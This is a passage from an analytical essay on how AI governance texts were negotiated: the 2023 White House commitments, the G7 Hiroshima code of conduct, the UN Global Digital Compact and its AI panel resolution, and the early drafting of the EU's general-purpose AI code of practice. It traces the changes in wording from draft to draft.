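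The report seems to have influenced the agenda more than the wording. Disinformation, fairness and intellectual property were prominent in the answers, but none had its own principle in the ministers' September list. That list follows the White House commitments much more closely.

### The company commitments of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to test models internally and with outside experts, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised tools to identify AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what each model can and cannot do, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

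The White House released the finished text without its drafts, so the bargaining behind it is less visible than the G7's. Some clauses look like the result of negotiation with the companies. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they do not cover GPT-4, Claude 2 and other products that already existed. The labelling promise exempts the default voices of AI assistants, a product several technology companies sold. Companies need to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only when they judge disclosure to be responsible.

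The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. In the introduction, the Biden administration called them a first step towards binding obligations and said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". So before the OECD had finished its report, American officials already had a text that leading developers had accepted and a public aim of spreading it abroad.

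### Ten candidate principles in September

The ministers met online on 7 September and published ten principles that a future text "could include". Eight have a clear counterpart among the American commitments, often in similar words. The third, for example, is that developers should report publicly on models' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", a phrase that also appears in the White House text.

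The ministers added a principle on risk management plans and governance policies, and another on technical standards, which the American text had mentioned only in passing. They also referred twice to placing a system "on the market", a standard term in EU product law. This small addition suggests that European officials were adapting the American list to the legislation they were negotiating at home.

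The G7 ministers left out most of the detail in this version. The White House had listed biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks for testers to consider, but the ministers asked only for "appropriate safety measures" before deployment. Ministers can approve a short list of headings more easily than pages of instructions, and officials then have a settled outline to fill in.

### The October draft and a week of consultation

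The next public version appeared five weeks later, on 13 October, when the European Commission opened a survey on a draft that G7 ministers had agreed for consultation, according to the Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The G7 draft, which has the same title, contains eleven principles, each with a few sentences of explanation. The new principle deals with training data. The draft also extends the principle on weaknesses to incidents and patterns of misuse, and calls for independent external testing.

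The version of the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) that the German news service Table.Media put online appears to be an earlier one, and it still has traces of editing. One sentence refers to "this AI technology these technologies", with the old and new wording side by side. In the principle on standards, "where appropriate" comes after "adoption" in this version, both before and after it in the consultation draft, and only before it in the final text. The consultation draft reads as if someone had moved the phrase and forgotten to delete the original.

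Outside groups had to influence the text through a government. Respondents to the European Commission's survey had until 20 October to reply. The survey asked how important each principle was, how governments should monitor compliance and what was missing, according to Moody's in *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI*. The Commission planned to use the responses in its negotiating position, according to EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. In the United States, the patent office and the departments of state and commerce also sought comments on the draft, as Jones Day reports in *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023).

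One reply is public. Shrishak (2023) wrote *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. He proposed a principle requiring developers to withdraw systems whose risks they could not reduce, and asked that developers disclose near misses as well as serious incidents. Neither request appears in the final texts. He also wanted to move the draft's ban on harmful systems from the introduction into a numbered principle, but the governments kept it in the introduction and weakened it.

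The consultation covered the principles but not the code. The governments first published the code's longer instructions on 30 October. The leaders gave their endorsement only ten days after the survey closed, which left little time to analyse comments, let alone renegotiate a clause among seven countries and the EU.

### What the drafters borrowed, added and softened

The G7's final code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, has eleven actions under nearly the same headings as the October principles. The table compares four versions on the points where they differ most.

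| Subject | White House commitments, July | G7 ministers' list, September | G7 draft principles, October | Final G7 code, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Mostly models stronger than any yet released | Advanced systems, in particular foundation models and generative AI | Advanced systems, such as foundation models and generative AI | The "most advanced" systems |
| Testing | Internal and external, with named risks | "Appropriate safety measures" before deployment | Internal and independent external testing | The same, with seven named risks |
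| Weaknesses found after release | Rewards for outsiders who report them | Endeavour to find and reduce them | Consider helping outsiders to report them | The same, with rewards as an example |
| Risk management policies | No separate commitment | Develop and disclose plans | Develop, implement and disclose policies | The same, with staff training and regular updates |
| Data attached to AI content | Need not identify the user | No detail | Must leave out user information | Need not include user information |
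| Technical standards | Mentioned under other headings | "Alignment with" recognised standards | Adoption "where appropriate" | Adoption "where appropriate" |
| Personal and copyrighted training data | No commitment | Left for further consideration | Safeguards, controls and audits | Safeguards encouraged, no audits |

The code restored much of the detail that the ministers had left out in September. Its passage on cyber risks repeats the White House's reminder that offensive capabilities can also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Its instruction to set up an insider threat detection programme is nearly identical to the White House's. The White House's passage on weapons listed "design, acquisition, or use", and the G7 version omits the comma after "design".

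The borrowing may also explain why the code says in several places that organisations "commit" to do something, even though governments wrote it as voluntary guidance and no company had signed it. The verb made sense in the American document, in which companies made their own promises.

The G7 drafters also added material of their own, including nuclear risks, models that train other models, and threats to democratic values. They asked developers to consider chain reactions that could affect an entire city. They also called for regularly updated technical documentation, which the AI Act requires too. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said in the release carried by EU Reporter that the Act's key principles had inspired international work. The code's wording partly supports his claim, although its most specific instructions on testing and security are American in origin.

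Between October and the final version, the drafters also narrowed the text, limiting it to the "most advanced" systems without defining them. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) suggests that the loose definition probably reflects a wish to adapt to later technology. The loose definition also lets a company with a middling model decide that the code does not apply to it. The drafters added "where technically feasible" to the labelling clause and "where feasible" to the clause on managing risks throughout a system's life.

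The ban on harmful systems went through at least three versions. In the apparently earlier October text, the clause covers systems used "to commit human rights violations or abuses". The consultation draft has the shorter "violate human rights". The final principles, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, omit both phrases, though developers should still respect human rights and avoid substantial risks to them. The drafters also replaced "enable criminal misuse" with "promote criminal misuse" in the code, but not in the principles. This change makes the clause much less demanding, because few developers would promote a crime, even though almost any capable general-purpose model could enable one.

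While some changes weakened the text, the negotiation also made it somewhat clearer who should receive information on risks. The October draft had mentioned governments only in general terms. Under the final code, developers are asked to share this information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", and evaluation reports are added to the material they should share. Developers could still judge when sharing was appropriate.

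### The unresolved clause on personal data and copyright

Intellectual property was on the agenda from the start, and the members raised it again in the OECD questionnaire, along with privacy. The American commitments offered little to copy on either subject, because they treat intellectual property as something that developers own and should protect from theft, and privacy mainly as a subject for research. They contain nothing for authors and artists who objected to the use of their work in training.

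In September the ministers left copyright and data protection out of the ten principles but promised to "continue to consider" them as part of the same text. This kept both subjects on the agenda without delaying the rest of the list. Negotiators often set a clause aside in this way when they can agree on everything else.

By October the working group had a draft of principle 11, "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits". Under the draft, developers "should commit to" safeguards, particularly before and during training, for personal data, copyrighted material and data that could give a model harmful capabilities. They should also support appropriate transparency about their training datasets.

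The final heading refers explicitly to "protections for personal data and intellectual property", but the final text drops the audits and the references to timing and to data that creates harmful capabilities. In the G7 code, developers "are encouraged" to manage data quality and to adopt safeguards that respect privacy and copyright. Transparency is now one of several measures they "could" take, although the accompanying principles keep the firmer October sentence on datasets. Developers should still comply with applicable law, but this provision adds no new duty and leaves each member's copyright rules unchanged.

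Supporters of the clause seem to have accepted the weaker verbs its opponents wanted in exchange for a prominent heading, but no public document confirms this. The removal of the word "audits" does show that someone cared about the wording even though the clause is voluntary.

Developers gained some protection elsewhere. The code's drafters added to the action on sharing information that reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights, so a company can cite trade secrets when deciding what to disclose. The clause on labelling AI content also moved back towards the American text. In the October text, the attached data was to identify the service or model "without including user information", but in the final code it "need not" include such information, so a developer may include it.

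### Why each jurisdiction may implement the code differently

In May, before the drafting began, the leaders accepted that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary", as Ukrinform reported. In September the ministers in effect expanded on this by giving examples, such as legal frameworks, voluntary commitments or a combination of the two. The October and final versions drop the examples but allow jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches to implementing" the text.

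The EU needed the clause because its legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission represented the EU at the G7 but could not promise what law the Parliament and the member states would agree on. According to Moody's, the Commission stated that the principles had no effect on those talks. *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (European Commission, 2023) later described the code as a complement to binding rules.

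American officials had voluntary commitments but no comparable statute close to adoption. Habuka and Socol de la Osa group the United States with Britain and Japan, which favoured rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. Canada, like the EU, had proposed legislation covering many industries.

At an internet governance forum in Kyoto in October, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, called the voluntary code a strong basis for safety and a bridge until regulation was in place, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The code similarly calls on organisations to follow its actions while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". European officials could read this as a reference to the AI Act, while a government that preferred guidance could emphasise the word "governance". Unlike the American commitments,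 the code has no clause ending it when regulation comes into force.

In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the country's AI Strategy Council, presented Japan as a mediator between promoters of AI and supporters of regulation. This is the government's account of its own diplomacy. Reuters put Japan closer to the United States, among countries with a more hands-off approach than the EU. A chair doesn't have to be exactly in the middle to mediate, provided the other delegations trust it to record their objections fairly.

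The working group's members published no minutes and did not attribute amendments to delegations, so what each government argued there is mostly undocumented. Public statements show the EU and American positions fairly well but contain much less about what France, Italy, Britain or Canada wanted from particular clauses.

### How the deadlines worked

*G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (Table.Media, 30 October 2023) cites German government sources as saying that the G7 governments reached agreement while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate the next steps on AI. The timing suggests that direct contact between ministers or their staff may have helped to settle the last points, though what they discussed is not public.

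In a statement the same day, the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the principles and the code and called on developers to commit to applying the code. The statement came two days before the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, which the leaders mentioned in it. None of them publicly called the summit a deadline, but it gave them a reason to finish their own text before a larger group of countries met.

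The ministers had called the code one of the most urgent priorities, and they finished it before the broader principles for everyone who uses AI. On 30 October the leaders told them to complete the remaining work by the end of the year. Japan also had a practical reason to finish by then, because Italy would take over the presidency and the chair in 2024.

The pace of drafting left some inconsistencies. In the principles of 30 October, the G7 still promise to elaborate a code of conduct, even though the finished code was attached to the same statement. The code also refers to states' obligations "to ensure" respect for human rights, while the principles refer to obligations "to promote" it. Lawyers checking a treaty would probably have caught both problems, but they mattered little in these non-binding texts because no court would have to decide which verb prevailed.

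Unlike the trade negotiators of the Uruguay Round, the G7 officials met their deadlines, partly because they could settle a dispute by adding the words "as appropriate" or leave it for a later review. That fits Fearon's argument that parties bargain less stubbornly over a text they expect to revise. But the G7 is a small group of allies, and it began with a text that major developers had accepted, so the non-binding form does not fully explain the speed.

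Ministers endorsed the full package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December. It combines the OECD report, principles for all AI actors, the code for developers and a programme of joint projects. The ministers had added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use, under which users should improve their digital literacy and their ability to deal with risks such as disinformation. The code kept its eleven actions because the new principle was not aimed specifically at developers. The leaders approved the ministers' work later that month, according to *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a briefing on international developments from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

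### Whether the code was too vague to use

In a 2024 report, CSIS wrote that the eleven principles were too vague for developers to sign up to or implement without more detail. It wanted companies and governments to turn them into tasks that someone could monitor. The Japanese government helped fund the report, so the criticism came from a supporter of the process. Shrishak objected to the code being non-binding, because a person harmed by an AI system could not use it to complain to a regulator or go to court.

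Japan's government acknowledged that the drafters had used "a certain level of abstraction" so that people with different views could agree. Matsuo considered the specific passages an achievement in the circumstances and stressed the value of finishing in seven months while the technology was changing quickly. The drafters had described the code as a non-exhaustive list and a living document. On this view, it was a first version to which governments could add detail once they had an agreed outline and some experience of using it.

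The criticism is accurate for most of the actions. The code calls for testing for cyber and weapons risks but does not specify how dangerous a result would have to be before a developer should delay a release. None of the published versions contains a numerical threshold or a deadline for developers, so negotiators did not remove such terms after September. They may have discussed them earlier, or known that nobody would accept them. However, CSIS's phrase "high-level principles" understates the detail under some headings, especially on security and the contents of public reports.

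The first version of the code extended to other developers much of what a few American companies had already promised. For those companies, the main additions were governance policies, technical documentation and some attention to personal and copyrighted data. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the code's principles fitted well with policies across the G7, which made agreement easier but also means that the code involved little change for governments. The promise to revise the code answers the criticism of vagueness only if governments later add the missing detail, and the leaders promised updates only "as necessary".

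## Settling disputed wording between governments

The G7 code needed the consent of seven allied countries and the EU. In 2024 the 193 member states of the United Nations negotiated the Global Digital Compact. Some of them dispute ideas the G7 governments take for granted, such as that companies and campaigners should have a say in governing the internet. Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, the Swedish and Zambian ambassadors to the UN, co-facilitated the talks and drafted the text.

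The zero draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, and the later drafts of 15 May and 26 June are public. The next version, the UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024), is dated 11 July and became public through a leak. Readers can compare the four drafts line by line, but none of them shows which delegation asked for a change.

### Ways to close a gap between two wordings

Putting disputed wording in square brackets means no delegation has to concede early. But a delegation loses almost nothing by adding a bracket and can later trade it for something it wants, so texts tend to grow. In May, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, congratulated the co-facilitators on cutting more than 70 pages to 13 (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2024). The zero draft had also been 13 pages long, so the longer version was presumably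 that draft with the delegations' amendments. The co-facilitators, Eneström and Milambo, then chose the wording themselves, and the AI paragraphs in their revisions contain no brackets. This kept the text readable, but outsiders could no longer see the rival wordings.

Reusing agreed language from earlier texts saves time because delegations need no new instructions from their capitals to accept it. In February 2025, a discussion paper for talks on a UN scientific panel (UN, 2025) began with AI's potential to "bring new opportunities for socioeconomic development and accelerate the progress and achievement" of development goals. Natorski quotes the same words from a 2024 General Assembly resolution. But reused wording also keeps the compromises made in the earlier text, and a delegation can choose whichever earlier text suits it.

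Drafters can also keep a topic in the text but weaken the verb or add a qualifier. In UN usage, to "request" the Secretary-General to act is stronger than to "invite" him. In July the draft Compact requested UN agencies to support its implementation, but by late August it only invited them to do so "within their existing mandates", which gave them no new powers. "As appropriate", which the G7 drafters also used, is looser still, and a critic can hardly prove that anyone broke a commitment qualified this way.

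Negotiators can avoid arguing over what belongs on a list by marking it as non-exhaustive. The June and July drafts thank UN bodies "including but not limited to" four named agencies, so no agency could complain of being excluded. But such a list gives little guidance on anything it omits, and the named items still get more attention.

Negotiators can deliberately leave a dispute unresolved by choosing ambiguous words that both sides can accept. In April the Compact's fourth objective was "equitable international data governance", but by June the drafters had replaced "international" with "interoperable". Supporters of common rules could still hope for them, while opponents could read the new word to mean separate national rules that work together. The opponents included the EU, whose statement on the June draft said it could not support an intergovernmental framework on data (EU, 2024).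 Clearing up an ambiguity also has risks. When a later draft spoke of "building on" an internet forum, Paul (2024) wondered on a mailing list for observers whether to ask for the clearer "strengthen" or accept the uncertainty.

Moving a matter to the preamble usually weakens it, because the preamble sets out background and aims while the operative paragraphs set out action. In the Compact, however, a similar move broadened a limit on military AI. In June the drafters limited one AI paragraph to "the non-military domain". In July they moved that limit to an opening paragraph, where it covered the whole Compact. An annex lets officials negotiate a subject separately, but the annex's adoption depends on the main document. The Compact was an annex to the Pact for the Future, so a dispute over the Pact on the day of adoption put both at risk.

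Delegations also trade one paragraph for another, or one word for another within a sentence. The June draft gave the UN "a critical role to play in enabling and supporting" AI governance. The July draft called the role only "important" but added "shaping" to the UN's functions. This looks like a trade in which supporters of a strong UN accepted a weaker adjective in return for a broader role, although no public document confirms one. After a trade, two clauses that made sense separately may no longer fit together.

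### Four AI clauses in the Global Digital Compact

The table follows four clauses from the zero draft to the text that the General Assembly adopted in September.

| Version | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Scientific panel's reports | Dialogue on AI governance | Money for AI in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | States "commit to adhere" to it | Every six months, with early warnings if needed | Annual, among outside experts and government safety institutes | Global fund with a target of $100 million in 2025 |
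| First revision, 15 May | One of the "voluntary instruments" to respect | Reports at no stated interval | Annual contact group of government experts | The same fund |
| Second revision, 26 June | A framework to take "into account" | Annual | Annual, among states, with advice from others | Fund with no amount |
| Third revision, 11 July | The same | None mentioned | Governments and others, at no stated interval | An invitation to develop "innovative financing options" |
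| Adopted text, 22 September | The same | None mentioned | Governments and others, at no stated interval | A request for voluntary options that take the fund proposal into account |

UNESCO's member states had adopted its recommendation by consensus in 2021, so the co-facilitators could reasonably have treated it as agreed language. Delegations still refused to promise to "adhere" to it. The May revision accurately called the recommendation voluntary, but this was hard to reconcile with a promise of "full respect". The June wording resolved this by asking states only to take the recommendation into account. No published statement identifies who objected. One likely source of difficulty is that American officials had not negotiated the recommendation, because the United States had left UNESCO before 2021 and rejoined only in 2023.

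At first, the scientific panel was to issue reports, develop common methods of assessment and definitions of AI, and support academic partnerships. By July, states promised only to establish a panel "to promote scientific understanding" through assessments. They also asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two new co-facilitators to work out the panel's terms of reference in a separate negotiation. Postponing the details allowed states to agree to create the panel while they still disagreed about its powers.

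*Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, by Surasky (2024), an analyst who followed the talks on his blog, treats most of these July changes as losses of precision or scope. That is a fair reading of the panel clause. The change to the dialogue is harder to judge, because the July text dropped the annual schedule but opened the dialogue to more participants. The June draft would have brought together "Member States", with other groups supplying advice, whereas the July text involved "governments and all relevant stakeholders". Between the two drafts, the EU had said that it could not support centralised structures that marginalised companies, academics and campaigners.

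In its statement on the June draft, the EU said that it did not understand what the fund would add and feared it would divert scarce money from existing programmes. Less than two weeks later, the co-facilitators replaced the fund with the invitation to develop financing options. The timing suggests that the EU influenced the change, though other donors may well have made the same point in private.

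Supporters of the fund then regained part of what they had lost. Surasky reports that the August revision changed the invitation to the Secretary-General into a request and asked him to consider a UN advisory body's proposal for a global AI fund. The drafters also specified that any financing would be voluntary and removed the phrase "especially in developing countries" from the sentence on investment. The original $100 million would also have come from voluntary contributions, so in practice the opponents' main gain was that states no longer promised to create the fund.

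### How the silence procedure worked

In their letter of 3 June, Eneström and Milambo said they wanted consensus before a UN development forum in July. They circulated the third revision of the Global Digital Compact on Friday 12 July and gave governments until 3 p.m. the following Tuesday to object. Under this procedure, governments that do not object are taken to agree. The General Assembly first used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). The procedure spares delegations a meeting and lets a government with small doubts accept the text without openly endorsing it.

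But the procedure can encourage objections. Veni Markovski, who followed the talks for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, explained that only paragraphs that drew an objection would reopen. A delegation unsure about a paragraph therefore had to object by the deadline or risk losing its chance to change it. The G77, the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that objected. Eight consecutive AI paragraphs reopened, including those on the panel and the dialogue.

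Surasky considered the early use of the procedure unwise. When countries with opposing aims all object, the penholder has probably misjudged how close they are to agreement. The early use also made the talks less open, because the co-facilitators had published the earlier drafts but not this one. Campaign groups complained about this in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), three days after the deadline.

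The co-facilitators tried the silence procedure again on 27 August, and two days later they announced that governments had broken the silence. Surasky names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as the objectors. They challenged more than 20 paragraphs, including a call for "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in AI governance and the provisions on the panel and the dialogue. Some also wanted to restore earlier UN language on technology companies' respect for national laws and add a ban on unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions that states impose without UN approval. Surasky suspected that the sanctions demand was a way to weaken the process.

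On 9 September the co-facilitators stopped looking for a text that everyone would accept and sent a version to the President of the General Assembly. Surasky compared the versions and found that they had changed the substance of only one paragraph, on internet shutdowns. States would still promise to refrain from shutdowns, but the co-facilitators deleted the requirement that any other restrictions on access comply with international law. They left the disputed AI paragraphs unchanged, so the remaining opponents would have to give way or challenge the text in public.

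Surasky feared that the Global Digital Compact might need a vote. Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future on 22 September, as the summit opened, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The Assembly still adopted the Pact and the Compact that day. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China* reports that Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. A government that dissociates itself puts on record that it does not share the consensus, but it does not prevent the others from adopting the text.

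### The panel and dialogue resolution of August 2025

In January 2025 UN members began to negotiate the details they had put off, with Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators. The co-facilitators started with an "elements paper", which outlined the proposed contents, and stated that it did not necessarily propose language for the draft. This let governments discuss what the AI panel should do before they had to defend particular wording. The zero draft followed on 19 March, and delegations went through it in five readings between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025).

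Under that draft, which the business organisation ICC (2025) quotes beside its own proposed edits, the panel "shall provide" assessments of AI's opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts. It would also identify "model biases". The draft applied "shall", the usual treaty verb, to a body that the Assembly itself was creating. A resolution can give firm instructions to a UN body without legally binding governments.

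Much of the argument was about who would choose the panel's members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the revision of 15 May, which provided for 40 members and an appointment committee of 20. States would nominate and elect ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. This compromise would have required an election to form the committee before anyone could choose the panel's scientists. The final resolution dropped the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them.

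The co-facilitators' third revision, issued on 24 June, stated that the resolution covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Compact already had that limit, so delegations wanted to repeat wording they had already agreed. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* reports that the G77 and China said in June that they could not support the draft as it stood. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August, five months after the zero draft.

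When negotiators removed the annual report from the Compact in July 2024, they only postponed the question, and the resolution later restored the report. The panel must publish one summary report a year, which should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording that closely resembles a phrase the UN's climate science panel has long used. The report will synthesise existing research without telling governments what to do, so states that had feared an intrusive panel could accept it.

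### An expert draft at UNESCO

UNESCO separated drafting from negotiation. A group of 24 experts wrote a draft recommendation in 2020, and government representatives met in the spring and early summer of 2021 to amend it. Because the experts had not agreed to the text on behalf of any government, the representatives could seek changes to any line.

The Compact's co-facilitators were diplomats who needed the delegations' confidence throughout, and they adjusted the text after every round. Their zero draft was still as ambitious as expert drafts often are, with numbers and intervals that states could later remove. The two methods may therefore differ more in when governments start to object than in what they finally accept.

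States avoided one predictable dispute by not giving a single definition of AI in the adopted recommendation, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the recommendation asks member states to apply it voluntarily, through legislation or other measures. The voluntary form probably made it easier to accept. The refusal in 2024 to promise to "adhere" to the same text shows that consensus on a recommendation does not commit governments to stronger wording about it later.

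### Whether delegations fight less over non-binding words

Officials negotiating the Global Digital Compact argued over its wording even though it would not be legally binding. They disagreed about whether to call the UN's role in AI governance "central", "vital", "critical" or "important". By September 2024 they had worked on the text for 18 months, and governments had twice "broken silence", which means objecting to a draft before the deadline after which it would be treated as agreed.

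The speed of the talks is better evidence for the claim. States took less than six months to get from the Compact's zero draft to adoption, and a little over five months for the 2025 resolution. The Council of Europe's binding AI convention took more than a year to get from a revised zero draft in early 2023 to adoption by ministers in May 2024, although fewer countries took part, which should have made agreement easier. But the convention contained more detailed duties, and the UN negotiators had a summit date to meet in 2024, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of legal force.

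Whether a text is binding may matter most at the end of a negotiation. An opponent of a non-binding code can argue hard over the wording and then let the text through. Russia and its allies challenged many of the Compact's paragraphs, but Russia could dissociate itself afterwards and carry on as before. A government can also decline to join a treaty, but it would still have reason to worry that binding rules among other states might affect its companies or trade.

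Some parts of the Compact were disputed more than others. Between April and July, negotiators barely changed the sentence about AI's "immense potential" for development, but they rewrote the clauses on the panel, the dialogue and the fund in every or almost every revision. Those clauses would create institutions, which a General Assembly resolution can do even though it cannot bind states to change their own AI policies. This fits the prediction that bargaining is hardest over wording that will have practical effects. The argument over UNESCO's recommendation fits it less well, because the disputed sentence created nothing.

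One reason to contest such a sentence is that later negotiators will probably copy it. The Compact asked for partnerships to offer training, increase access to AI resources and support small businesses. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Member States Pledge to Narrow Digital Divides, Strengthen AI Safeguards* reports that states included the same three items in a later UN document on digital policy. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, organises an account of its AI work under the Compact's numbered paragraphs in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*.

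Governments also use international wording to defend policies at home. Devex's *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* describes an informal Chinese-led bloc that wanted international justification for tighter control of social media. Such a government can use a sentence about companies respecting national law to defend its policies, even if the sentence has no legal force. Its critics benefit from a reference to human rights law because campaigners can cite it against the government. In August the objectors challenged a commitment to make national laws on digital technology comply with international human rights law.

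Accepted wording is also difficult to take back. After the June revision the EU publicly regretted weaker references to human rights, because deleting a phrase between drafts can suggest that states no longer mean it. Agreed wording also stays in place when a government changes. The United States had taken part in the Compact talks under President Biden, but under President Trump its representative rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN. By then the other states already had an agreed text to cite and a dialogue to attend. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* also finds American scepticism of voluntary compacts.

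### Signs of a failing draft

A draft can fail because the parties never agree on it, or because they agree only after removing anything that would change what they do. Growing length is a warning sign of both failures. The Compact went from 65 numbered paragraphs in April to 76 in May, and its AI section from 9 to 15. Some of this growth came from splitting long paragraphs, so the paragraph count alone is weak evidence. A more worrying sign is a text that gets longer while the tasks it assigns shrink, as the scientific panel's did between April and July.

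Another warning sign is a run of paragraphs in which states only recognise problems or recommit themselves to older documents. Some repetition protects agreed language from people who want to drop it. A useful test is whether deleting a paragraph would leave anyone with less to do. Deleting the July draft's statement that AI governance needs an "agile, multi-disciplinary and adaptable" approach would not reduce anyone's work.

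Duties assigned to nobody are easier to spot. In the same draft, international cooperation "is required" to make AI rules compatible, but no one is named to do that work. Numbers are a less reliable guide. Negotiators removed the $100 million for AI but kept an aim to increase the data available for tracking development by 50 per cent, without saying how much each country should contribute. The request to appoint new co-facilitators had no numerical target, but it named the President of the General Assembly and the session in which he had to act. Costa Rica and Spain were working as co-facilitators within four months of the Compact's adoption.

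## Drafting with the companies that will sign the EU codes of practice

The EU gave developers a direct part in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, whereas the developers that the G7 code addressed were not part of the working group that wrote it. General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code between October 2024 and July 2025. Providers, the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market, commented on each draft and met the experts in separate workshops before deciding whether to sign.

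### Why the AI Act relies on a voluntary code

ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* argues that because they were rushed, legislators left much of the rules' content to later guidance.

In November 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that it should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have to write model cards explaining how a model works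 and what its limits are, and a governance body could check them. The three governments wanted no sanctions at first but accepted that penalties might follow if developers broke the code.

They got only part of this. Under the Act, every provider must document its models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Breaches can bring fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025).

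*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, argues that negotiators severely weakened these duties in December 2023 and left important safeguards to the code. The joint paper may well have contributed to that outcome. But a voluntary way of meeting enforceable duties is still stronger than self-regulation without sanctions.

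The legislators also had a practical reason to use a code, since standards would probably not have been ready in time. Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Farrell and Emborg (2025), who work for two organisations that follow the Act closely, say that writing these standards often takes up to three years. The duties on general-purpose models would apply just twelve months after the Act entered into force. By August 2025 the Commission had not yet drafted a request for standards on these models.

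Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, and it set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could issue its own common rules. Companies therefore had a reason to help finish the code, because otherwise they might have faced binding rules over which they had less influence.

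### What a company gets for signing

Under a legal rule called the presumption of conformity, regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the duty the standard covers. MediaLaws says that signing the code has the same effect. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says the effect is similar, but notes that only harmonised standards can provide the presumption itself. The drafts support CSIS, since in all three the signatories recognise that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

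The benefits of signing are mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office will concentrate on checking whether signers follow the code. A provider that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the code, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Farrell and Emborg add that the Commission may consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Even a company that refuses to sign has to study the code, because it indicates how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

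Signing places little legal burden on a company. The company may withdraw at any time, and it has to sign again before an updated version applies to it. It can also leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of the code for the duties that chapter covers.

### Thirteen penholders and nearly a thousand participants

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024, together with a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. CSIS reports that the Office had first leaned towards drafting in private and changed its approach under public and political pressure. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening plenary on 30 September. More than two-thirds were individual experts and academics, 21 per cent were from industry, and only 4 per cent were model providers.

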